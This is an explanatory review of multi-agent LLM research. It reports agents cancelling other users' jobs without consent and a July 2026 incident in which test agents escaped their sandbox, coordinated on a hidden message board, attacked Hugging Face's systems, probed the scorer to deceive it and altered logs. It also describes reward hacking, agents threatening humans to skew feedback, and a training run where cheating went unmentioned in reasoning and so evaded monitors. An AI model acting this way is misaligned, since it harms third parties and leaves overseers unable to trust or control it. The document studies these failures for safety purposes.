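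GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. Rewarding agents for the group's total score could therefore teach them to cancel each other's work without asking. To prevent this, a developer would need to penalise the interference separately or remove the agents' ability to do it.

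In the clinic, direct messages between agents didn't always help. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without them and 69.5% with them, probably in part because the agents could already read shared patient notes. In scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact for 57% of the patients that Opus 5 teams missed, so missing information doesn't explain most of these failures. The agents often booked these patients on a later day rather than move a routine appointment.

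New instructions required every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. They raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both new rates are higher than the coordinators', but only the teams had these instructions, so a coordinator that had them might do better still.

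The group orders failed mostly because of timing. The special request reached the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed episodes, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47–67%. The agent honoured the request 56–68% of the time if it had read it and 19–36% if it had not.

To test fixes, Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which the team had failed:

| Change | Opus 5 honours the request | Sonnet 5 honours the request |
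|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on items and the owner's confirmation | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The first row matters because almost half of the failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded on a second try with no change. Adding a lead agent helped a lot with the computing budget but did not help here, because a lead can also place the order before it reads the messages.

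None of these experiments trained the agents, and each agent's prompt contained only its own user's request. The experiments show that separate goals and poor procedures can produce a bad result without hostility, but they can't show whether a reward for helping other users would fix it. Unlike any team member, the coordinator has both everyone's information and everyone's goals. Giving every team member all the requests, while each still served one user, would help separate the effects of information and goals.

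### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. The agents ran mainly on an internal research model, with a smaller number on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research also investigated the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,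 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The July evaluation did not train the agents, so any effect rewards had on their behavior came from earlier training. The rest came from the evaluation's tasks and environment.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's technical report describes two training tasks in which agents were rewarded for cheating. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see, and it got hold of the original and copied it. In the other, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page offered no way to do so. The agent gave itself more control over its environment than it was meant to have and changed the time. OpenAI found that both cheating and this kind of probing became more common during training that contributed to the main model.

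Tasks with no legitimate solution make the problem worse. OpenAI tries to remove them from training but doesn't catch them all. In May, for example, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet with data from online files it had no permitted way to open.

GRPO illustrates the effect, though OpenAI may have used a different method. The model learns nothing from a group of 64 failed attempts at an impossible task. If one of the 64 succeeds by cheating, its advantage is √63, or about 7.9. On a task that half of the attempts solve honestly, one successful cheat gets an advantage of only about 1. So cheating is the only thing the model can learn from an impossible task, and it is strongly reinforced.

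A reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else also gives agents no incentive to give up, because stopping early scores the same as failing after days of work. A developer could give a reward of 0.2 for reporting that a task looks impossible. An agent would then tend to report whenever it estimated its chance of success at below 20%. But it would abandon hard tasks that it could have solved one time in six, and developers want those tasks solved. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

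OpenAI trains its models to hand parts of a task to other agents and exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool found other ways to share information. OpenAI believes they had generalised from training in which collaboration was useful. In a run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

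Training an agent as a helper could also teach it to obey the wrong agents. A helper earns reward by carrying out its lead agent's requests. If every request in training comes from a legitimate lead, an agent that follows anyone's requests earns the same reward as one that follows only its lead's, so training doesn't favor the second. The two behave differently only when an agent other than the lead makes a request. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration might explain why agents accepted assignments from the board, but they did not investigate this.

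The agents' behaviour fits that explanation better than it fits simple self-interest. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own task to gather information for the others. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." The sacrifice was often small, because many of these agents believed they could no longer get a passing score. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer.

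### What the evaluation added

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators put the share of impossible tasks at 30–40%. The figures can differ because the creators counted tasks that are impossible by the intended method, while an agent may get the answer another way.

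OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to use the board. Because so many agents ran at once, those that were struggling could find others in the same position.

The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Many had already found the correct answer by cheating, but their instructions required a particular method. After reading the benchmark's paper, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had found the answer, and they spent days looking for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so the agents could have received full marks without deceiving it.

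The agents thus got no credit from the scorer for the attack. They were pursuing a score they imagined, as one would expect from a model trained to aim for whatever the grader would reward. The instruction alone could also explain the behaviour, since an agent told that it will fail unless it uses a certain method has a reason to pretend that it did. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to tell some agents that nobody will score the task and check whether they still cheat.

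Messages from other agents then weakened their hesitation. One agent reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope", but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Anderson argues that a group of agents can lack safety properties that its members have, and this incident is a good example. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but very few held back. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

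### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scorer worked. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack found that about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators had little time to check the AI's labels and warn that the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI also says that thinking about the scorer kept agents going, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

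The two accounts differ more on whether the agents tampered with records of their actions. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all the alterations were apparently small tests. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a different copy of the records.

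Only OpenAI has given an account of training's role, because the outside investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out deliberate deception.

OpenAI had access to the training runs, so its examples are good evidence that particular cheats received reward. The rising rates are weaker evidence, because the model also became more capable during training, and a more capable model finds more ways to cheat. OpenAI hasn't reported training a copy of the model without the unsolvable tasks or without the collaboration training, which would be the direct test.

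The evidence that the setting mattered is stronger. OpenAI later built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary tests, using the prompt and software from its products could reduce such attacks more than a hundredfold compared with the simpler prompts it uses for research models. This doesn't change the model's weights, so any tendency to attack that came from training remains and could reappear in any setting that lacks those instructions.

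OpenAI therefore also plans to use more reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour in training, to reward honesty about failure, and to intervene when misbehaviour in a training run passes a set threshold. It also plans to train agents to resist manipulation through channels they can't verify. That last change needs care, because messages on the board sometimes held agents back, and an agent trained to ignore every message from a stranger would ignore those too. For example, when one agent asked whether it should email a researcher to get access to a dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

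## Is the joint behaviour chaotic in the mathematical sense?

Three agents that keep shutting down each other's programs are chaotic in the everyday sense, but the mathematical sense is narrower. A mathematically chaotic system follows a fixed rule, stays within limits without settling or repeating, and makes tiny differences at the start grow exponentially.

The usual measure of this growth is the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after a time t is roughly

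d(t) ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formal definition of the Lyapunov exponent, λ, as the average exponential growth rate of the gap between two trajectories over a very long time, as the starting gap shrinks to zero. If the gap doubles every round, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, and a gap of one millionth grows to about 1 in 20 rounds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely then extends an accurate forecast by only ten rounds.

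| Behaviour | Same start again | Slightly different start |
|---|---|---|
| Settling at one point | Same path | Gap shrinks (λ below 0) |
| Cycling | Same path | Gap stays small (λ = 0) |
| Chaos | Same path | Gap grows exponentially (λ above 0) |
| Randomness | Different path | Different path |

Behaviour can look disorderly without being chaotic. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes two LLM agents that played a repeated game without talking. They cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. Each then copied the other's last move, which produced a short cycle in which one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 both had stopped trying to cooperate, and they reached a fixed point, defecting until the end.

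### Rock, paper, scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed that true chaos can arise when two simple learners play rock-paper-scissors. Each player has a probability for each move and adjusts it by this rule:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

Here x and y are the two players' move probabilities, and A is the first player's payoff table. The term (Ay)ᵢ is the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current mix, and x·Ay is the first player's overall average payoff. A move therefore becomes more likely when it earns more than that average. The second player follows the same rule with its own payoffs.

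Like this equation, GRPO compares results with an average. GRPO is also a type of policy-gradient training, and Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) note in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a basic form of such training approaches this equation once random effects average out.

The first player's payoffs are as follows, and the second player always gets the exact opposite:

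| First player / second player | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | ε | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | ε | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | ε |

In the ordinary game, a tie scores 0, so ε = 0. In one run, the first player starts with 50% rock, 1% paper and 49% scissors, and the second with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Paper is then the first player's best move, scoring 0.25 on average, while rock scores 0 and scissors −0.25. The player's overall average is −0.12. Rock's share therefore grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, but paper's grows at only 0.01 × 0.37 = 0.0037, because the player rarely uses it yet. By the time paper becomes common, the opponent's mix has changed too, so both players keep adjusting to each other.

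Sato and colleagues changed only the tie payoff and computed the largest Lyapunov exponent for five starting points, which differ in how often the first player begins with paper. The values are in thousandths:

| Tie payoff ε | 1% paper | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 49.0 | 35.3 | 16.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 28.1 | 12.1 | 0.2 |

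In theory, every exponent in the first row is exactly zero, so values as small as those are numerical error. With no payoff for ties, the players' strategies circle regularly from all five starting points. When each tie transfers 0.25 from the second player to the first, three of the five paths become chaotic. An exponent of 0.049 means that a small gap between two paths doubles about every 14 units of time.

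This is the clearest case of a modest reward change altering how agents behave together. The game is still zero-sum, and still has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. A potential-based bonus could not have had this effect, because it would cancel out of this learning rule as it does under GRPO. The outcome also depends on the starting strategy. At ε = 0.50, a player that starts by playing paper 4% of the time ends up on a chaotic path, while one that starts at 5% stays on a regular one.

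Sato and colleagues note that on every path, the players' long-run average payoffs equal their equilibrium payoffs (ε/3 for the first player). Only the payoffs on individual steps swing more widely, so a developer who watched just the average reward would miss the change. In other settings, chaos can lower average payoffs. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a model in which agents with closely aligned interests learn in steps of a fixed size. Their behaviour can become chaotic, and they then do worse on average than at equilibrium because they keep failing to coordinate.

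### More moves and more players

Randomly generated games can help show whether rock-paper-scissors is a special case. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studies two-player games of this kind, with 50 moves for each player. Each player keeps a score for every move. At each step, the player multiplies the old score by 1 − α and adds what the move would have earned on average against the opponent's current mix of moves. The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(β × score). A large α makes players forget quickly, and a large β makes their choices sensitive to small differences in score.

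Play stabilised when players forgot quickly and the game was nearly zero-sum. When players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated to each other, play usually didn't stabilise, and many of its paths were chaotic. In the most complex example, a player would use a move often for a while and then almost never, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Galla and Farmer suggest that such high-dimensional behaviour is practically impossible to forecast from past play.

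Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended this to p players. When payoffs are unrelated and each player has a very large number of moves, they calculate that learning settles at a single point only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 3.30 for five and 4.95 for ten, so larger groups have to forget faster or react more weakly to settle. The formula marks only where learning stops settling. Sanders and colleagues also computed Lyapunov exponents and are confident that most of the unsettled motion in competitive games is chaotic, but they don't present the values. They acknowledge that long cycles can be hard to tell from chaos, and that some paths look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle. Their simulations compared with the theory went up to five players, with only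 four moves each at that size, because the payoff tables grow so fast.

If the players' payoffs tend to rise and fall together, as they do under a team reward, long memories lead to many stable end points instead of chaos. Two runs can then end very differently because they started in different places, even though neither is chaotic.

These results describe a typical random game, but LLM agents don't play random games. In a random game, the payoff from one combination of moves is unrelated to the payoff from any other. A seller's profit at $2.14, by contrast, is usually close to its profit at $2.15 unless the one-cent cut attracts many customers. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, defection always pays more, so simple learners tend to move towards a fixed point. The formula therefore doesn't show that ten trading agents will probably behave chaotically.

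The role of forgetting may carry over better. Forgetting pulls a player back towards using all its moves equally, much as GRPO's penalty for drift pulls a model back towards its reference copy. By analogy, a strong penalty should help several learners settle, though it would also limit how much they can learn.

### Telling chaos from chance

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so two runs from the same start will differ even if their behaviour isn't chaotic. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick its most likely token, reduces this variation but often doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents. For one model, the median position of the first differing token was 5 with ordinary sampling and 56 at temperature 0. For another, the positions were 9 and 32.

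Rounding is one reason, because computers store numbers with limited precision and graphics processors may add them up in a different order each time. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) set up a near-tie between two possible next tokens, then tested a grid of changes to the input, each no larger than about a hundred-millionth. In about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points, the two points produced different winning tokens. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent this, because it controls only the random draws.

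To test for chaos, a researcher first has to show that an exact rerun gives an identical result. If that is impossible, the researcher can compare pairs of undisturbed runs to measure how much they differ by chance. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) repeatedly fed a model its own output and sometimes inserted extra text. Up to 67% of the disturbed runs ended in a different state from the matching undisturbed runs. But two undisturbed runs also ended differently about 35% of the time, so the inserted text accounted for at most about 32 percentage points.

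The next step is to vary the size of the starting difference. In a chaotic system, a difference ten times smaller still grows to full size, but takes longer. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.049, the delay is ln 10/0.049, or about 47 units of time. If random draws cause the separation, shrinking the starting difference hardly delays it. If the system has two stable end points, most small differences disappear, and only those near the boundary between the two can grow.

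### Measurements on groups of language models

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) comes closest to measuring a Lyapunov exponent in a group of LLM agents. Committees of five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose among three options. Exact reruns on the researchers' own hardware gave identical results. The researchers then wrote 20 versions of each of 12 questions, changing the wording or formatting but not the meaning. The committees' preferences drifted apart between versions in nearly every case, and the final decision often changed.

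They also ran committees on commercial models at temperature 0, this time repeating the same prompt. To estimate growth, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the average distance between runs in rounds 3 to 20. On a health-policy question, the results were:

| Committee | Slope per round | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
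| Several models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Several models, with roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

A positive slope doesn't require exponential growth. If the runs drifted apart at random from a common start, their distance would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, and the same fit would give a slope of 0.051. If the distance grew by an equal amount each round, the slope would be 0.102. All four slopes are below 0.102, so ordinary drift could produce slopes of this size. Shimao and colleagues also say that their index does not prove chaos.

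Showing the agents 3 past arguments instead of 15 lowered the slope in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it, so the reuse of old arguments seems to be part of the cause. The researchers did not vary any rewards in these experiments.

In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested much smaller disturbances by nudging a model's internal numbers once while it was writing. When the two leading tokens were nearly tied, the text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials. The text did not change in any of the 2,560 trials where one token had a clear lead. They followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion, and three led to a different decision.

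The joint behaviour looks more like a threshold effect than textbook chaos. The agents pass each other text, so a small change inside one agent reaches the others only if it changes a token. In a chaotic system, almost any difference, however small, would eventually grow.

Large effects can also be reproducible. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave two copies of GPT-5.2 the same persona in either a plain or a descriptive format and had them play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation averaged 98.2% with the plain format and 23.0% with the descriptive one, over 30 runs each. Against fixed opponents, the format's average effect was only 27.1 percentage points. Interaction also amplified the effect in Claude and Gemini models but slightly weakened it in a DeepSeek model. A reproducible average shift shows strong sensitivity to the prompt,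 but it doesn't show that runs starting close together separate exponentially.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) reports large differences between runs without any sign of chaos. Twenty Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, and their prompts stated the payoffs. Position 12 had the highest payoff on one scale, up to 8.4, and position 0 had a separate bonus of 6. Agents also earned a little for staying near their neighbours. In seven of eight runs the group gathered at or near position 12, and in the eighth almost everyone went to position 0.

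Raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 didn't move the group towards position 0, but reducing the payoff at position 12 from 8.4 to 2.4 moved every agent to position 0 in all eight runs. A group with two stable end points responds like this, because a change in payoffs has little effect until it makes the other end point clearly better. Within each run the agents bunched together and stayed there, whereas chaotic behaviour would have kept changing.

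Groups of LLM agents can also be fairly predictable. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites recent work that forecasts what a population will do from how a single agent responds.

### Differences between training runs

All these measurements used models that had finished training, so they track how a conversation or a game unfolds. Sato's and Galla's models instead describe how policies change as the players learn. A trained pair could have stable conversations after a chaotic training run, or the reverse.

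Rudd-Jones and colleagues measured exponents during learning, but in small neural networks. The exponent was about zero in four of their five tasks, including the prisoner's dilemma. It was 0.039 in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A positive exponent normally counts as evidence of chaos, but they interpret this one as cycling, partly because the path's estimated dimension was 1.15, close to a simple loop's dimension of 1. Random exploration can keep a cycle going and push nearby paths apart. In a related test, learners that had stopped exploring by the end of training settled at a fixed point.

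For language models, the evidence of chaos is mostly that training runs ended differently. Some of Piche and colleagues' runs produced greedy agents instead of reciprocating ones. But the runs had different random seeds, so they sampled different games and generated different text throughout. A system with two stable outcomes and ordinary noise would produce the same pattern. Large differences between training runs are well documented, but they don't show that training is chaotic.

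In a direct test, a researcher would first check that an exact rerun of training gives identical results. They would then make two copies of a saved pair of models, change one copy's weights by a tiny amount, and train both with the same random draws, tracking how far the two copies' choices diverge on a fixed set of situations. Comparing weights instead could mislead, because models with different weights can behave alike. Repeating the test with smaller changes would show whether the divergence grows exponentially, and repeating it with a different reward would show whether the reward is responsible.

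The answer would affect what a developer should do about unreliable training. If noise is the cause, larger batches should help. If there are two stable outcomes, the developer can change the payoffs or the starting model so that training stays well away from the boundary between them. If training is chaotic, larger batches may only delay the divergence, and the developer would do better to train several pairs and test each one before using it.

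## Which other changes to rewards and rules have been tried?

An agent that defects on a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gets 5 while its partner gets 0, but many people would not take the 5. In 1999, the economists Fehr and Schmidt explained this by supposing that people dislike being ahead of others and dislike being behind even more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues turned both dislikes into a training reward in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018).

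### Counting what the others get

In a group of N agents with payoffs r, agent i's reward becomes

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they compare to guilt. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If two agents earn 5 and 1, the first agent's reward is then 5 − 0.05 × 4 = 4.80 and the second's is 1 − 5 × 4 = −19.

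These weights would not make agents cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma:

| This agent / other agent | Own payoff | With α = 5, β = 0.05 | With α = 5, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates / cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects / cooperates | 5 | 4.75 | 2.50 |
| Cooperates / defects | 0 | −25 | −25 |
| Defects / defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent still does better by defecting on a cooperator unless β is above 0.4. Even then, mutual defection remains an equilibrium because an agent that cooperates alone does so badly, and envy makes its outcome worse. Envy can help only if agents can act against whoever is ahead.

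In an experiment by Hughes and colleagues, five agents collected apples, and any of them could fine another, which lowered its own payoff by 1 and the target's by 50. Suppose there are only two agents and the other one is ahead by 2. With an envy weight of α = 5, envy lowers the agent's reward by 10. If it fines the other agent, it loses 1 but wipes out the other's lead, so its reward rises by 9. An agent rewarded only for its own payoff would just lose the 1.

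In one game, Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. One envious agent among the five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that picked too much. But the fines destroyed much of what the group gained. In the other game, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply. Envy didn't help there, since fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Guilt helped, and in groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned.

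The agents' payoffs arrive at different times, so the researchers compared running totals in which older payoffs count for less. When they delayed the extra reward, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the reward worked partly by warning the agents before they could learn from an empty orchard.

Guilty agents are easy to exploit, and Hughes and colleagues found that most of the group had to be guilty for cooperation to last. A guilty negotiator would have a similar problem. In the rice negotiation, a seller with β above 0.5 would prefer an even split, at $1.50, to any higher price. But the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit, so a buyer that can pay $2.00 but claims a limit of $1.60 makes $1.30 look like an even split. Training could compute the seller's reward from the true limits, but after training the seller would have to rely on the buyer's claim, and its guilt would give the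 buyer a new reason to understate its limit.

### Moral rewards for a language model

The agents in those apple games were small neural networks. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a language model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with moral rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

One of their rewards, the utilitarian one, is the same summed reward that left Piche and colleagues' agents open to exploitation. Another is deontological, meaning it depends on a duty rather than on results. The agent loses a fixed amount ξ if it defects on a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0. Its own payoff doesn't count, so this reward gives it no reason to prefer either move after its partner defects.

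Tennant and colleagues also combined this penalty with the agent's own payoff. With the payoffs in the table above, defecting earns an agent between 1 and 2 more than cooperating in a single round, so a penalty above 2 makes cooperation the better move after the partner has cooperated. No penalty applies after the partner has defected, so defection is then the better move. The result is tit-for-tat, apart from the first move. Unlike Advantage Alignment, this method doesn't need the partner's payoffs. But somebody has to define defection in advance, which is harder when two agents are drafting a contract than when they are choosing between two labelled moves.

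The moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned from its own payoffs. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other two-player, two-move games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the model had learned anything general. This is a good objection, because a model that had learned only to copy its partner's last move would look principled in every game of this kind. Piche and colleagues' games about dividing goods, where a prompt to play tit-for-tat didn't work reliably, would be a harder test.

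*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested whether describing the moral stakes in the prompt could replace training. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a shared fund, agents given an explicit moral context often failed to act on it, particularly when doing so lowered their own payoff.

A third approach is to train on examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices for a selfish agent and a moral one in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, then trained GPT-4o to imitate them. The moral agent comes from an economic model called *homo moralis*, which gives some weight, κ, to what the agent would earn if everyone acted as it does. In the simultaneous game, if the partner cooperates with probability q, such an agent cooperates when

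κ > (1 + q)/(3 + q)

This threshold for κ is one third when the partner is certain to defect and one half when it is certain to cooperate, so an agent with κ above one half cooperates with everybody, including partners that exploit it. Imitation avoids the noise of reinforcement learning, but it requires working out the right choices beforehand, which nobody can do for an open-ended negotiation.

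### Paying each other to cooperate

An agent can also change its partner's incentives by paying it to cooperate. Defecting earns at most 2 more per round than cooperating, so a payment of slightly more than 2 for each cooperative move makes cooperating the better choice. If both agents pay and cooperate, the payments cancel out and each keeps 3.

In 2020, a team led by Jiachen Yang introduced Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), in which each agent learns a second function that sets how much reward it gives other agents based on their actions. The agent therefore has to see all their actions, and it needs time to learn which rewards work.

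Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that payments can stop working when the scale of the rewards changes. If a developer starts counting profit in cents instead of dollars, defection earns up to 200 more per round, so a payment of 2 hardly matters. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't help. Altmann and colleagues note that it leaves the ratio between payoffs and payments unchanged.

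Their own method, DRIVE, uses differences between the agents' rewards, which change along with the scale. After each round, an agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward, u_i, to its partner. The partner subtracts this from its own recent average, ū_j, and returns the difference:

Δ = ū_j − u_i

The sender adds Δ to its reward, and the partner subtracts Δ from its own. In larger groups, each sender uses the lowest reply it receives, so the neighbour it has exploited most determines the penalty.

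Suppose one agent keeps defecting and the other keeps cooperating. The defector sends 5. The cooperator's average is 0, so it replies with −5. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5.

| This agent / other agent | Own payoff | With DRIVE, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates / cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Defects / cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Cooperates / defects | 0 | 5 |
| Defects / defects | 1 | 1 |

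Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. The rewards take time to swap completely, because the defector's new reward is its partner's recent average. The first time an agent betrays a partner that has been averaging 3, it gets about 3, the same as for cooperating. Each further betrayal lowers the partner's average, so the defector gets less.

Altmann and colleagues trained agents in four games, with 20 runs for each method. In one game, an agent gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. With stable rewards, DRIVE did about as well as an older method that uses incentives of a fixed size. The researchers then changed the rewards during training by raising them gradually to five times their original size, shrinking them to under 2% of it, raising them in steps, or making them rise and fall. Agents trained with DRIVE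 stopped cooperating only briefly, when the rewards were close to zero. The older method failed in nearly every case. LIO still did well in the coin game with four agents but did much worse elsewhere.

Neither DRIVE nor LIO was tested on language models, and DRIVE depends on agents reporting honestly. In the two-agent version, a defector that never sends its reward keeps the full 5. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange, but a defector facing a trusting partner has little to give up. They acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation. By the formula, a partner that understates its average by 10 moves 10 units of reward from the sender to itself. A developer that trains both agents can compute all the figures correctly in its own program, but two rival companies would each have to trust the other's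 figures.

### Influencing the reward that another agent learns

LIO and DRIVE change another agent's reward openly. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) warn in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* that agents may also do this covertly. Developers often have an agent infer its reward from a person's feedback instead of writing the reward by hand. A second agent can then manipulate that person to change what the first one learns.

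Their example has two teams, each made up of a human and an AI agent that produce vaccines of two types. A team's reward is

R = θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type, and θ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly its human prefers the first. The agents don't know θ and have to infer it from what the humans say. Each option yields either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each.

Suppose each agent makes its own batch, and θ is 0.8 for the first team and 0.2 for the second. If both humans answer honestly, the agents make 90 vaccines of each type, and both teams score 90. Now suppose the first team's agent threatens to destroy all the vaccines unless the second human asks for type one. The second human's best response is to give in, because refusing would leave their team with 0. Both agents then make type one, so the first team scores 0.8 × 180 = 144 and the second scores 0.2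 × 180 = 36. The second agent did what it was trained to do, but it was wrong about what its human prefers.

Ward and colleagues suggest building in the assumption that people want similar things, so that an agent learns about its own human by watching the other one. This requires the two humans' values of θ to differ by at most 1/18. If the humans name different types, their values lie on either side of one half, so neither can give their favourite a weight above 5/9. Making 90 of that type is then worth at most 90 × 5/9 = 50, no better than making 50 of each. The agent can now learn something useful from the other human's honest answer, which a threat would spoil.

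The fix works only until the agent is certain of its reward, because it then has nothing more to learn from the other human. A reader commenting on an informal version of the paper added that an agent surrounded by many people could learn from some of them and manipulate the rest. The assumption is also false in a negotiation, where the buyer wants a lower price and the seller wants a higher one.

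The vaccine game is a worked example rather than an experiment, but what it describes could happen wherever a company trains its agent on customers' ratings. After a poor deal, a seller's agent could offer the buyer a small discount for giving the buyer's own assistant five stars. If the assistant's developer trained on those ratings, the assistant would learn to make more deals like it.

### Penalties for visible misconduct

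If training on profit makes agents lie, developers could try to detect the lies and deduct points for them. Google has warned about a closely related idea. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describe a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released.

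According to the passage quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the model cheated 100 times at the start, and the 26% rise reflects the number of cheats, it would have cheated 126 times at the end. The cheats it did not write about would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those it wrote about would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

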